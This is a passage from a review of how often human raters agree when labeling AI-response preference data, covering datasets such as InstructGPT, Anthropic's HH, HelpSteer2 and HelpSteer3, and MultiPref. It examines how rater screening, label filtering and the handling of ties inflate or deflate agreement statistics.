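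Combining labels from several raters reduces that kind of scatter. In the part of the summary training data where enough raters had labeled the same items, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would not have corrected the 2019 raters' preference for copying, because a majority vote preserves any preference that most raters share.

### Raters left to their own judgment

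Anthropic took the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which introduced the widely used HH dataset. Raters talked with an AI model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two responses. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make the dataset as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

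They also chose raters differently. About 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers read samples of their conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied, because they thought people who write well and have interesting discussions judge responses better. They banned a few people for very poor work but never filtered anyone by agreement.

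Bai and colleagues checked afterwards and found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of some 320 examples, which they call "poor" compared with the OpenAI projects. Agreement corrected for chance is about 0.26. If each example contributed one independent comparison, the 95% interval for the 63% figure is about 58% to 68%. Because the dataset leaves out the weakest preferences, agreement on everything raters saw would probably have been lower.

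Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. Their preference model (their term for a reward model) predicted crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on these examples than on the full test set. If the examples were unusually hard or badly labeled, 63% underestimates agreement across the whole dataset.

The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained only on crowdworkers' labels. This seems to be because a model trained on many people's choices mostly learns what the raters have in common, rather than one person's lapse of attention on one pair. The larger of the main reward models in the summary project reached a similar level, agreeing with researchers 78% of the time, about as often as a single rater did.

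Raters can share the same mistakes. Anthropic's researchers wrote a separate set of test comparisons, and the preference model scored the response they intended higher 86% of the time. In one of its worst failures, on a question about how US presidential elections work, the model scored a detailed answer with subtle errors much higher than one that admitted ignorance. The researchers wrote both answers, so the pair was unlike the model's training data, but the mistake is consistent with raters rewarding confident detail and seldom checking facts.

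### What screening does to the agreement figure

The 63% for HH and the 77% for summaries measure different things. The summary team trained its raters to agree with researchers and removed those who did not, so its figure partly reflects that training and screening. The InstructGPT team also screened its raters for agreement. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the team set a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with the researchers.

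When a team hires raters for agreeing with its researchers on a test, part of the agreement it measures is luck. Suppose 100 candidates would each agree with the researchers on 70% of pairs in the long run, and the team hires everyone who scores above 75% on a test of 50 comparisons. About 22 candidates would pass, with an average score of 79%, but their agreement on new pairs would fall back to 70%. A team that reports the test scores of the people it hired will therefore overstate their agreement, even if the test was fair.

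Checking the chosen raters on new pairs solves this problem, but agreement can still rise simply because the test removed people with different tastes. Suppose that 60 of the candidates share the researchers' taste and agree with them 80% of the time, while the other 40 have a different taste and agree 50% of the time. The whole group averages 68%. If the test removes exactly those 40, agreement rises to 80% and stays there on any new sample. The remaining raters will also agree with one another more, even though none of them has learned anything and the instructions are no clearer.

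The 80% would accurately describe how well the remaining raters reproduce the researchers' choices, but it could not show that the instructions are clear or that other people share the standard. To find that out, a team would have to report agreement for everyone who read the instructions, including the people it turned away.

Removing raters can also change what a dataset appears to show about people's preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues removed raters whose answers were inconsistent with their own earlier ones, which is easier to defend than removing raters who disagree with a researcher. Even so, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

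Stricter screening does not necessarily produce a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates did not help the reward model. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than the rest, but including them still improved the model's accuracy. The team had already dismissed its weakest raters, so these results do not show that the initial screening was useless.

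### Unclear instructions or different values?

Whether disagreement with researchers is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the researchers' judgment to cases the researchers have no time to label. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the people the system will affect.

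In the first role, the researchers' labels are the right standard, and Coyne places both OpenAI summary projects and InstructGPT there. Stiennon and colleagues write that their goal was summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". If raters are supposed to represent a community, however, removing those who disagree with the researchers defeats the purpose. Coyne reads the HH project as gathering evidence. If that reading is right, 63% agreement with Anthropic's staff is not obviously a defect. Stiennon and colleagues doubt that researchers' labels should be the gold standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and they suggest hiring raters from the affected groups.

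Low agreement can also mean that nobody told the raters what their role was. InstructGPT's raters were told that responses should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that this doesn't specify whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own opinions.

A comparison from the summary project shows how hard it is to tell whether raters disagree because the instructions are unclear or because their values differ. A Reddit user was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and about organizing her bridal party. Summary A covered both worries but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, but they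 also said there were no hard and fast rules for such trade-offs and raters would learn through practice and feedback. Part of the standard was therefore unwritten. A stricter rule could have settled this case, but the researchers would first have had to decide how much an error matters.

A written rule can work very well for a narrow question. In *CompOrca* (2026), two people used a fixed codebook to judge, yes or no, whether responses in training data complied with the request. They agreed on 96.7% of 150 examples, for a kappa of 0.93. That is far higher than anything in the preference projects, but they did not have to judge which of two acceptable responses was better.

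Longer rules can be hard for people to apply consistently. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people detailed definitions of harmful content, one of them more than 300 lines long. For nonviolent crime, three human raters were not unanimous on 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for three AI models reading the same document. Pairs of human raters therefore agreed about 80% of the time, and pairs of models about 94%.

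Berlin and Swanda then examined 91 cases where the human and AI majorities differed. Some human raters had filed a conversation under a related category instead of judging it against the definition. Others had reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules. Both groups departed from the instructions rather than expressing different values, and Berlin and Swanda think better training would probably reduce the second kind of error. They work for Cisco and recommend replacing the human raters with AI models. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they read the document correctly, since they may share a misreading.

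A rater can also follow a written standard faithfully and still miss its purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used AI judges to assess whether models obeyed their developers' published rules. Under one OpenAI rule, an assistant should try to prevent imminent harm but offer only generic advice and a disclaimer. The rule was at fault, because the judges applied its wording correctly when they marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which might save someone's life.

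Outside experts do not provide a firm standard either. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares labels from MT-Bench's authors with labels from the experts they recruited. On 246 comparisons where neither group was internally divided, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time, so in most of the differing cases one group chose a tie and the other chose a winner. The paper also examines MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts labeling a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

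## How much do raters agree with each other?

Two people who independently pick the better of two AI responses make the same choice roughly 60% to 77% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement mostly falls between 0.25 and 0.5. Some published figures are far higher, up to 0.89, but they come from datasets whose developers had first removed the most conflicting labels.

### Percentages from OpenAI's raters

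*WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and answers questions with references. The team designed a long procedure to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible. Raters assessed how trustworthy each answer's references were and how well they supported each claim, then gave a final verdict on a five-point scale with "Equally good" in the middle. They checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, but did not have to research whether it was true. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, although for most of the project raters had to complete every step in only a tenth of comparisons.

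The researchers also labeled about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, and a rater and a researcher agreed 74% of the time. If one person chose a tie and the other chose a winner, that counted as half an agreement.

The agreement rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They choose the same winner in 60, opposite winners in 17, and both choose a tie in 3. In the other 20, only one of them chooses a tie.

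| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 63% |
| Half credit when only one rater chooses a tie | 73% |
| No pairs in which either rater chooses a tie | 78% |
| Full credit when only one rater chooses a tie | 83% |

Half credit keeps chance agreement close to one half. If a share t of all labels are ties and the rest divide evenly between the two sides, chance agreement is (1 + t²)/2. With 20% ties, chance agreement is 0.52, and 73% agreement converts to a coefficient of 0.44, compared with 0.46 if there are no ties. A reader can therefore convert agreement to a coefficient fairly safely without knowing how often raters chose a tie.

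Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors, took no screening test and produced no training data, but its members agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

This fits poorly with the idea that screening raises agreement. The 4.7-point gap is probably not due to chance, since it is about 2.4 times its standard error if the margins are standard errors, and a larger multiple if they are 95% intervals. One possible reason for the gap is that the screening test selected for something other than agreement. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful responses. A rater who notices a subtle problem will disagree with one who misses it.

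The two groups may also have judged different pairs. Training raters ranked several responses at a time, mostly from similar models. The second group helped evaluate the finished models, some of which were much better than the GPT-3 baselines. Agreement between researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* varied by about 15 points with the difficulty of the comparison, so a difference in difficulty could easily account for the 4.7-point gap. The InstructGPT figures show that people can reach 77% agreement without screening, but not that screening lowers agreement.

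Another experiment suggests that the screened raters had much in common. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the held-out group. If the groups' preferences had differed greatly, the drop would have been larger.

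### Labeling the HH data again

Each pair in Anthropic's released HH data has a single label, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the original raters agreed. The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported was between crowdworkers and researchers. Two studies from 2025 recruited new people to relabel some of the pairs.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), De Langis, Walker and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of the dataset, leaving out the longest texts. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and had three people judge each pair. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which means two raters agreed about 62.5% of the time if the two options were used equally often. The new raters matched the original labels 59% of the time, for a coefficient of about 0.18.

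The interface blurred all the text, and participants had to move the mouse over words to read them, which let the researchers measure how much each person read. Disagreement apparently did not come from careless reading, since raters who agreed had looked at 58% of the words and raters who disagreed had looked at 57%. Those who disagreed also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and went back and forth between the responses more often, which looks more like indecision than haste.

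Participants often skipped the ends of responses, especially those they rejected, and some choices are hard to explain. When a prompt asked for interesting flavorings for beef patties, at least one rater rejected a response suggesting a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix in favor of one claiming that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The slow, unfamiliar interface may also have affected people's choices.

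*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compares two ways of labeling 720 HH pairs, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The labelers were 33 graduate students in computer science. They had an hour of training, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Each student scored responses separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses directly, with ties allowed. Two students labeled each pair.

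| Agreement between two students | Separate scores | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, or both tied | 54% | 59% |
| Anything except opposite winners | 86% | 81% |
| Half credit when only one has a tie | 70% | 70% |
| Weighted kappa for the winner | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The third row averages the first two and applies the WebGPT rule. Separate scores led to fewer opposite winners, but only because one student's scores tied more often. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that they have no evidence that direct choices are more reliable, and the table supports that conclusion.

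The tie option also explains much of the apparent gap between the two HH studies. In the direct-choice condition, 20% of labels were ties, which implies that both students chose a tie in about 9% of pairs. The students agreed on about 72% of the pairs in which neither chose a tie, compared with 62.5% agreement in the Prolific study, where participants had to pick a winner every time. If the students had also been forced to choose, and had agreed on half of the pairs that either had called a tie, their overall agreement would have been roughly 65%.

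Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked whether raters disagreed on the same pairs in both formats. The correlation was only 0.2, from which they infer that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair. However, two labels per pair are too few to establish this. Suppose two raters disagree half the time on hard pairs and 20% of the time on easy ones, and there are equal numbers of each. If two raters labeled every pair and two new raters then did the same in the same format, the correlation between the two sets of disagreements would be only about 0.1, because most of the variation would come from whether those particular raters happened to disagree on a given pair.

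Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's scores with the same student's direct choices, and the winner or tie matched 60% of the time. Direct choices by two different students matched 59% of the time. Students reversed their own preference less often than they contradicted another student's (12% against 19%), so they did have some stable preferences. But much of the disagreement in HH labels seems to come from people who would not reliably agree with themselves, as the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also suggested.

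Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of pairs on which two students' direct labels were at least three steps apart. Weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. Some rise was inevitable, because the filter removed the largest disagreements and weighted kappa depends on how large the disagreements are.

### How HelpSteer2 reached 0.79

Nvidia used similar filters on a larger scale. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored each response for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. At least three people scored every response, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness.

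| Stage | Weighted kappa for helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 |
| After clearer guidelines, removal of raters and selection of the three closest labels | 0.706 |
| After removal of samples that were still in dispute | 0.791 |

After the initial collection, the researchers and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions. Scale AI reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed those from raters it did not trust and raters who consistently disagreed with others. If a response had more than three scores, the team kept only the three closest together. It finally dropped about 10% of samples because the remaining scores for at least one response still differed by more than two points. Overall, the project left out about half of all annotations.

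Only the clearer guidelines could have helped people judge better. The other changes can raise kappa even if nobody's judgment improves, and the published figures do not separate the two effects. Keeping only the closest labels can raise kappa especially sharply. If five people choose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three will always match, so a researcher who keeps three matching labels will report perfect agreement on every pair.

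The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but still large. If three people score every response at random from 1 to 5, their weighted kappa is 0. Dropping every response whose highest and lowest scores differ by more than two points removes 48% of the responses and raises kappa for the rest to 0.50. A filtered kappa of 0.50 can therefore come from raters who share no judgment. HelpSteer2's scores were clearly much better than random, because the same rule removed only about 10% of its samples.

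Removing whole raters probably excluded more annotations than these two rules did. HelpSteer2 had an average of 3.41 raters per sample. If that average covers everything collected, keeping only three per sample excludes about 12% of annotations, and dropping a tenth of the samples brings the total to about 21%. Other checks must have removed the rest of the excluded half.

Wang and colleagues wanted higher agreement because they were building training data and feared that noisy labels would make it harder for a model to learn what deserves a high score. They also acknowledge that raters can disagree because of personal preference, not just because they misunderstood the task. But the initial 0.465 is a better guide than the final 0.791 to how much two people who have just read the instructions are likely to agree.

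### Filtering or label format?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including those left out of the released dataset, for a total of about 12,000 pairs. They turned the scores into preferences by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's. A difference of one point counted as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The weighted kappa for these preferences was 0.389, about half the 0.791 for the released scores.

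Zhang and colleagues both undid the filtering and measured differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. Another Nvidia release helps to separate the effects of these two changes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published direct preferences from the same project. After scoring both responses, raters had said which they preferred on the six-point scale that HelpSteer3-Preference later reused. The team left out a tie option to discourage raters from avoiding a choice, although raters could say that neither response was valid.

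| What the label records | Filtering | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two helpfulness scores | None | 0.389 |
| Direct preference | None | 0.489 |
| Direct preference | Three closest labels; no pairs with a spread above two | 0.843 |
| Direct preference | As above, and no pairs with a rounded average of zero | 0.878 |

The first two rows differ, at least in principle, only in the type of label, and their kappas are 0.10 apart. Kappa rises by 0.35 from the second row to the third, where only the filtering changes. Filtering therefore has more than three times the effect of label format. The comparison is imperfect because the two types of label use different scales and the sets of pairs may not be identical. But label format also made little difference when the same students labeled the same HH pairs, with a kappa of 0.38 for score differences and 0.40 for direct choices.

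There is a good reason why score differences might agree less. Some prompts are easy and tend to produce two good responses, while others tend to produce two bad ones. Raters who recognize this will agree to some extent on the separate scores. Subtraction removes what the two responses have in common, but it keeps the errors in both scores. If separate scores have reliability ρ and the scores of paired responses have a correlation of r, the reliability of the difference is

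$$\rho_{\text{diff}} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

provided that the errors are independent. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves much like a reliability of this kind, so a correlation of just 0.12 would be enough to turn HelpSteer2's initial 0.465 into 0.39. A rater's general harshness works in the opposite direction, because it lowers agreement only on separate scores.

The last filter in the table removed 22% of the pairs. Many had ratings like −1, −1 and 1, where the three raters had only slight preferences and disagreed on the winner. Wang and colleagues considered these labels too uncertain for training. Removing them may be sensible for a reward model, but the final 0.878 therefore leaves out many of the pairs people found hardest to judge.

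Zhang and colleagues also analyzed MultiPref, where four raters compared each pair of responses and could choose a tie. Weighted kappa was 0.268, lower than the 0.389 for HelpSteer2. MultiPref's 189 raters, recruited through Prolific, labeled an average of 225 examples each, compared with about 75 each for the HelpSteer2 raters. Since the prompts, responses and instructions also differed, we can't tell from the kappas alone whether one group of raters was more careful.

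Zhang and colleagues found "diverging preferences" in 39% of MultiPref's response pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, meaning that raters chose opposite winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the datasets because MultiPref's fourth rater provides another chance to disagree. If 80% of people prefer response A, three randomly chosen raters will be divided 48% of the time and four will be divided 59%. Kappa avoids this problem because it averages over pairs of raters.

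### HelpSteer3-Preference and OpenAssistant

HelpSteer3-Preference, a large set of human preferences from 2025, was built by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, including specialists with relevant degrees, software experience or language skills. Wang and colleagues attribute its weighted kappa of 0.89 to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. They used the same main filters as for HelpSteer2-Preference, so the fair comparison is with that dataset's 0.843 or 0.878. The 0.89 does not show how much the specialists contributed.

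Even within HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa can differ between groups of raters who disagree by about the same amount. It is 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones, but the average squared difference between two raters, calculated from the published spread of the labels, was about 0.9 in both cases. The multilingual raters, who worked for a different vendor, tended to give milder preferences. That lowers the disagreement expected by chance, so the same actual disagreement produces a lower kappa.

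Some datasets provide no agreement figure. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages in 35 languages. Several people ranked the replies to a given message, and the team merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that accepts the strongest head-to-head majorities first and skips any that contradict those already accepted.

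The published rank is useful for training, but it doesn't show how close the vote was. A reply can rank first whether it beat its rival by nine votes to none or by five to four. Volunteers also earned points when other users ranked their replies highly, which gave them a reason to write what they thought those users would like. Without the separate rankings, a reader cannot tell how much the users' tastes agreed.

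### Which figures can be compared?

The table below converts percentages to approximate kappas only where the number of options and the treatment of ties make this reasonable. A dash means the figure is already corrected for chance or a conversion would be unreliable.

| Dataset and year | Who is compared | Label format and ties | Filtering or screening | Reported figure | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
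| TL;DR summaries, 2019 | Two raters | Best of four; no ties | Rater checks by vendor | 46% | 0.28 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two raters | Choice of two; ties excluded | Rater screening | 69–73% | 0.38–0.46 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Rater and researcher | Choice of two; ties excluded | Rater screening | 77% | 0.54 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Two raters | Five-point scale; half credit for ties | Paid trial | 73% | 0.44–0.46 |
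| WebGPT, 2021 | Rater and researcher | Five-point scale; half credit for ties | Paid trial | 74% | 0.46–0.48 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two training raters | Rankings; ties allowed | Rater screening | 72.6% | – |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two other raters | Rankings; ties allowed | None | 77.3% | – |
| HH, 2022 | Rater and researcher | Choice of two | Weakest preferences excluded | 63% | 0.26 |
| HH, new labels, 2025 | Prolific raters | Choice of two; no ties | Longest texts excluded | Alpha 0.25 | – |
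| HH, new labels, 2025 | Prolific rater and original label | Choice of two; no ties | Longest texts excluded | 59% | 0.18 |
| HH, new labels, 2025 | Two students | Direct choice; ties allowed | None | Weighted kappa 0.40 | – |
| HH, new labels, 2025 | Two students | Score difference; ties allowed | None | Weighted kappa 0.38 | – |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Volunteers | Merged rankings | Spam removal | No figure in main text | – |
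| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Raters | Separate scores | None at first, then heavy | Weighted kappa 0.465, then 0.791 | – |
| HelpSteer2, 2025 analysis | Raters | Score difference; ties allowed | Removed labels restored | Weighted kappa 0.389 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Raters | Six-point preference; no ties | None, then heavy | Weighted kappa 0.489, then 0.878 | – |
| MultiPref, 2025 analysis | Four raters | Preference with strength; ties allowed | None | Weighted kappa 0.268 | – |
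| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Raters | Six-point preference; no ties | Heavy | Weighted kappa 0.890 | – |

The two student rows can be compared most directly, because the same people judged the same pairs. The HelpSteer2-Preference figures before and after filtering are nearly as good for measuring the effect of filtering. The 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and the 0.268 for MultiPref can also be compared, since Zhang and colleagues calculated both in the same way, but the two datasets have different raters and responses.

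The percentages for the 2020 summaries and WebGPT are similar enough to compare, and two raters agree at nearly the same rate in both. The rows for a rater and a researcher can be compared with each other but not with the rows for two raters. The InstructGPT percentages are not converted because Ouyang and colleagues report them without a rule for ties.

The quadratic weighted kappa for preferences between two responses is 0.890 in HelpSteer3-Preference and 0.268 in MultiPref. This doesn't mean that one group of raters agreed three times as well as the other, because filtering can raise kappa substantially. In HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering raised it from 0.489 to 0.878 without any relabeling, an increase equal to more than half the gap between the other two datasets.

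## On which tasks and qualities do raters agree most and least?

Raters tend to agree most about whether a response is correct and about code they can run. They agree least about humor and taste. Agreement also depends on which responses researchers chose to compare, and this can matter more than the topic.

### Why coherence scored so low

Wang and colleagues calculated a separate weighted kappa for each of the five qualities that raters scored in HelpSteer2. The clearer guidelines and filtering described earlier raised all five kappas but hardly changed their order. The last column gives the standard deviation of the final scores, which run from 0 to 4.

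| Quality | Initial kappa | After improvements | Final kappa | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |

The top two rows are nearly the same finding, because correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94. Coherence had the lowest kappa until the final filtering, when it matched complexity. This is harder to explain, because noticing that a response contradicts itself should be easier than checking its facts.

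One possible reason is that nearly every response was coherent, with coherence scores averaging 3.64 out of 4. When almost all scores are high, even scores paired at random differ little, so a small amount of disagreement can lower kappa.

The published figures allow a rough test of this explanation. If two raters use the scale in the same way, randomly matched scores have an average squared difference of twice their variance, σ². The raters' actual disagreement is therefore

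$$D_o \approx 2\sigma^2(1 - \kappa_w)$$

This gives 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.48 for coherence. If the published spread is for averages of three raters' scores, which vary less than single scores, the corrected figure is about 0.78 for both. Either way, raters disagreed no more about coherence than about helpfulness, and the difference in kappa comes from the spread of the scores.

Two scores near the top of a scale can't be far apart, so close coherence scores don't show that raters are good at spotting incoherence. The low kappa also suggests that these labels don't separate more coherent responses from less coherent ones well. Unclear guidelines were partly responsible at first. Wang and colleagues had to clarify whether coherence covered earlier turns of the conversation, and kappa for coherence then more than doubled, the largest proportional rise of the five attributes.

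*Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, a 2026 study in which people judged replies to hateful and misleading posts, reports a similar problem. One judge found naturalness the hardest quality to compare because both replies were highly natural. In a second survey, where people scored the replies, they agreed most on whether a reply corrected the facts, but kappa was only 0.35.

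### Does it help to split the question?

When raters pick an overall winner, they must weigh several qualities against one another. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organized. The refusal is safer, but the other response does more of what the user asked.

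Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm, then rank the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, they collected a single overall preference on responses from the same round of the project.

| Question | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Which is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
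| Which is safer? | 66.53% | 0.33 |

Differences in raters' priorities could produce this result. Suppose all raters agree perfectly about which response is more helpful and which is safer, and the same response wins on both counts in half of all pairs. If half the raters put safety first and the other half put helpfulness first, two randomly chosen raters will agree on the overall winner 50% of the time in the remaining pairs. Agreement is then 100% on helpfulness and on safety, but 75% on the overall winner.

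Splitting the question keeps this disagreement out of the statistic, but someone still has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. In Safe RLHF, the researchers do this by setting a limit on average harm, and the training algorithm maximizes helpfulness within that limit.

The separate questions may also be easier because a refusal is usually the safer and less helpful response, so a rater can often answer both without reading closely. Dai and colleagues don't report how many pairs the percentages cover, so it is hard to say how precise the gaps are.

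They also report that researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones. These rates are weaker support than they appear, because approval must be a laxer test than independent labeling. Under the limit given earlier on agreement between two groups, raters who agree with one another 69% of the time could match even perfectly consistent researchers on only about 81% of pairs. The researchers were probably approving choices that they could defend but would not always have made themselves.

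*BeaverTails* (2023), a larger dataset, introduced the two-question scheme that Dai and colleagues adopted. Its raters agreed 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as Safe RLHF's 61.65% for a single overall question. The prompts and responses differ, so this doesn't refute the comparison within Safe RLHF, but it does show that asking separate questions doesn't guarantee high agreement.

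The same BeaverTails raters agreed much more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether a single response was safe. About 45% of responses were labeled safe, so this converts to a kappa of about 0.63, compared with 0.22 for the harmlessness ranking. The difference is probably because many pairs contain two safe responses or two unsafe ones. Raters can agree that both responses are unsafe and still have little basis for deciding which is worse.

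Raters may also fail to judge each quality separately. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared AI-generated research ideas on five dimensions, and alpha was about 0.60 on every one. Five independent judgments would probably not all be equally difficult, so the experts may have formed one overall opinion and applied it to every dimension. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's raters recorded separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as an overall choice, which might allow a better test of splitting a judgment into separate questions.

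### What do raters disagree about?

Zhang and colleagues sampled the pairs with diverging preferences described earlier and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

| Class | Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
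| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

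A prompt is underspecified when the two responses reflect different but reasonable interpretations of it. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust database, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response ran to 356 words and the other to 53.

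The two columns differ partly because of the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH data. HelpSteer2's raters were instructed to flag unsafe content, so they had fewer occasions than MultiPref's raters to disagree about a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then independently coded 50 new pairs from each. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders thus agreed only moderately on what causes disagreement. The samples are also small, and even with 100 pairs, a frequency of 38% has a 95% interval from about 28% to 48%.

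Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and that standard reward models should not treat them as noise. The taxonomy is a persuasive list of things people can reasonably disagree about, but it is weaker evidence about why these raters disagreed, because the coders inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters.

There is also no comparison group. Two responses often differ in length even when all raters prefer the same one. If coders also found a conspicuous length difference in 38% of those pairs, verbosity would not help explain the disagreement. To check whether verbosity is more common where raters disagree, researchers could have coders label a sample of pairs on which raters agreed alongside the disputed pairs, without telling them which were which.

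Nor do differences in style rule out inconsistency, since a rater may prefer the short necklace answer today and the long one next week.

### Agreement by task

In HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted kappa is almost identical across three categories: 0.897 for code, 0.896 for general prompts and 0.894 for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Wang and colleagues calculated these values after removing the pairs with the largest disagreements. If general prompts caused more disputes than code, the difference would show up mainly in how many pairs they discarded from each category, which they do not report. The lower figure for multilingual prompts, discussed earlier, combines 13 languages, so it does not show how well raters agreed in any one of them.

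*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by AI models, and three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Overall raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, but kappa ranged from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts. The same pool of experts worked under the same instructions, so differences in recruitment or label format can't explain the range.

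*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among researchers who compared AI answers to questions about scientific literature. For 100 questions in each discipline, a second expert from a closely related field repeated the comparison. Agreement was highest in healthcare, at 87%, and lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 78%. The 9-point gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

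The SciArena experts also repeated some of their comparisons after at least two weeks. Those in the humanities and social sciences matched their earlier choices 96% of the time, the highest rate of the four groups, even though they agreed with each other least. If the pattern is real, their disagreements come more from stable differences in judgment than from carelessness.

Three other projects cover code, images and office work:

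- In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the code from 470 conversations before choosing a winner. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time and with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time.
- *VisionArena* (2024) collects votes on conversations about images. Its experts, who were PhD students, agreed 77% of the time without ties and 59% with them.
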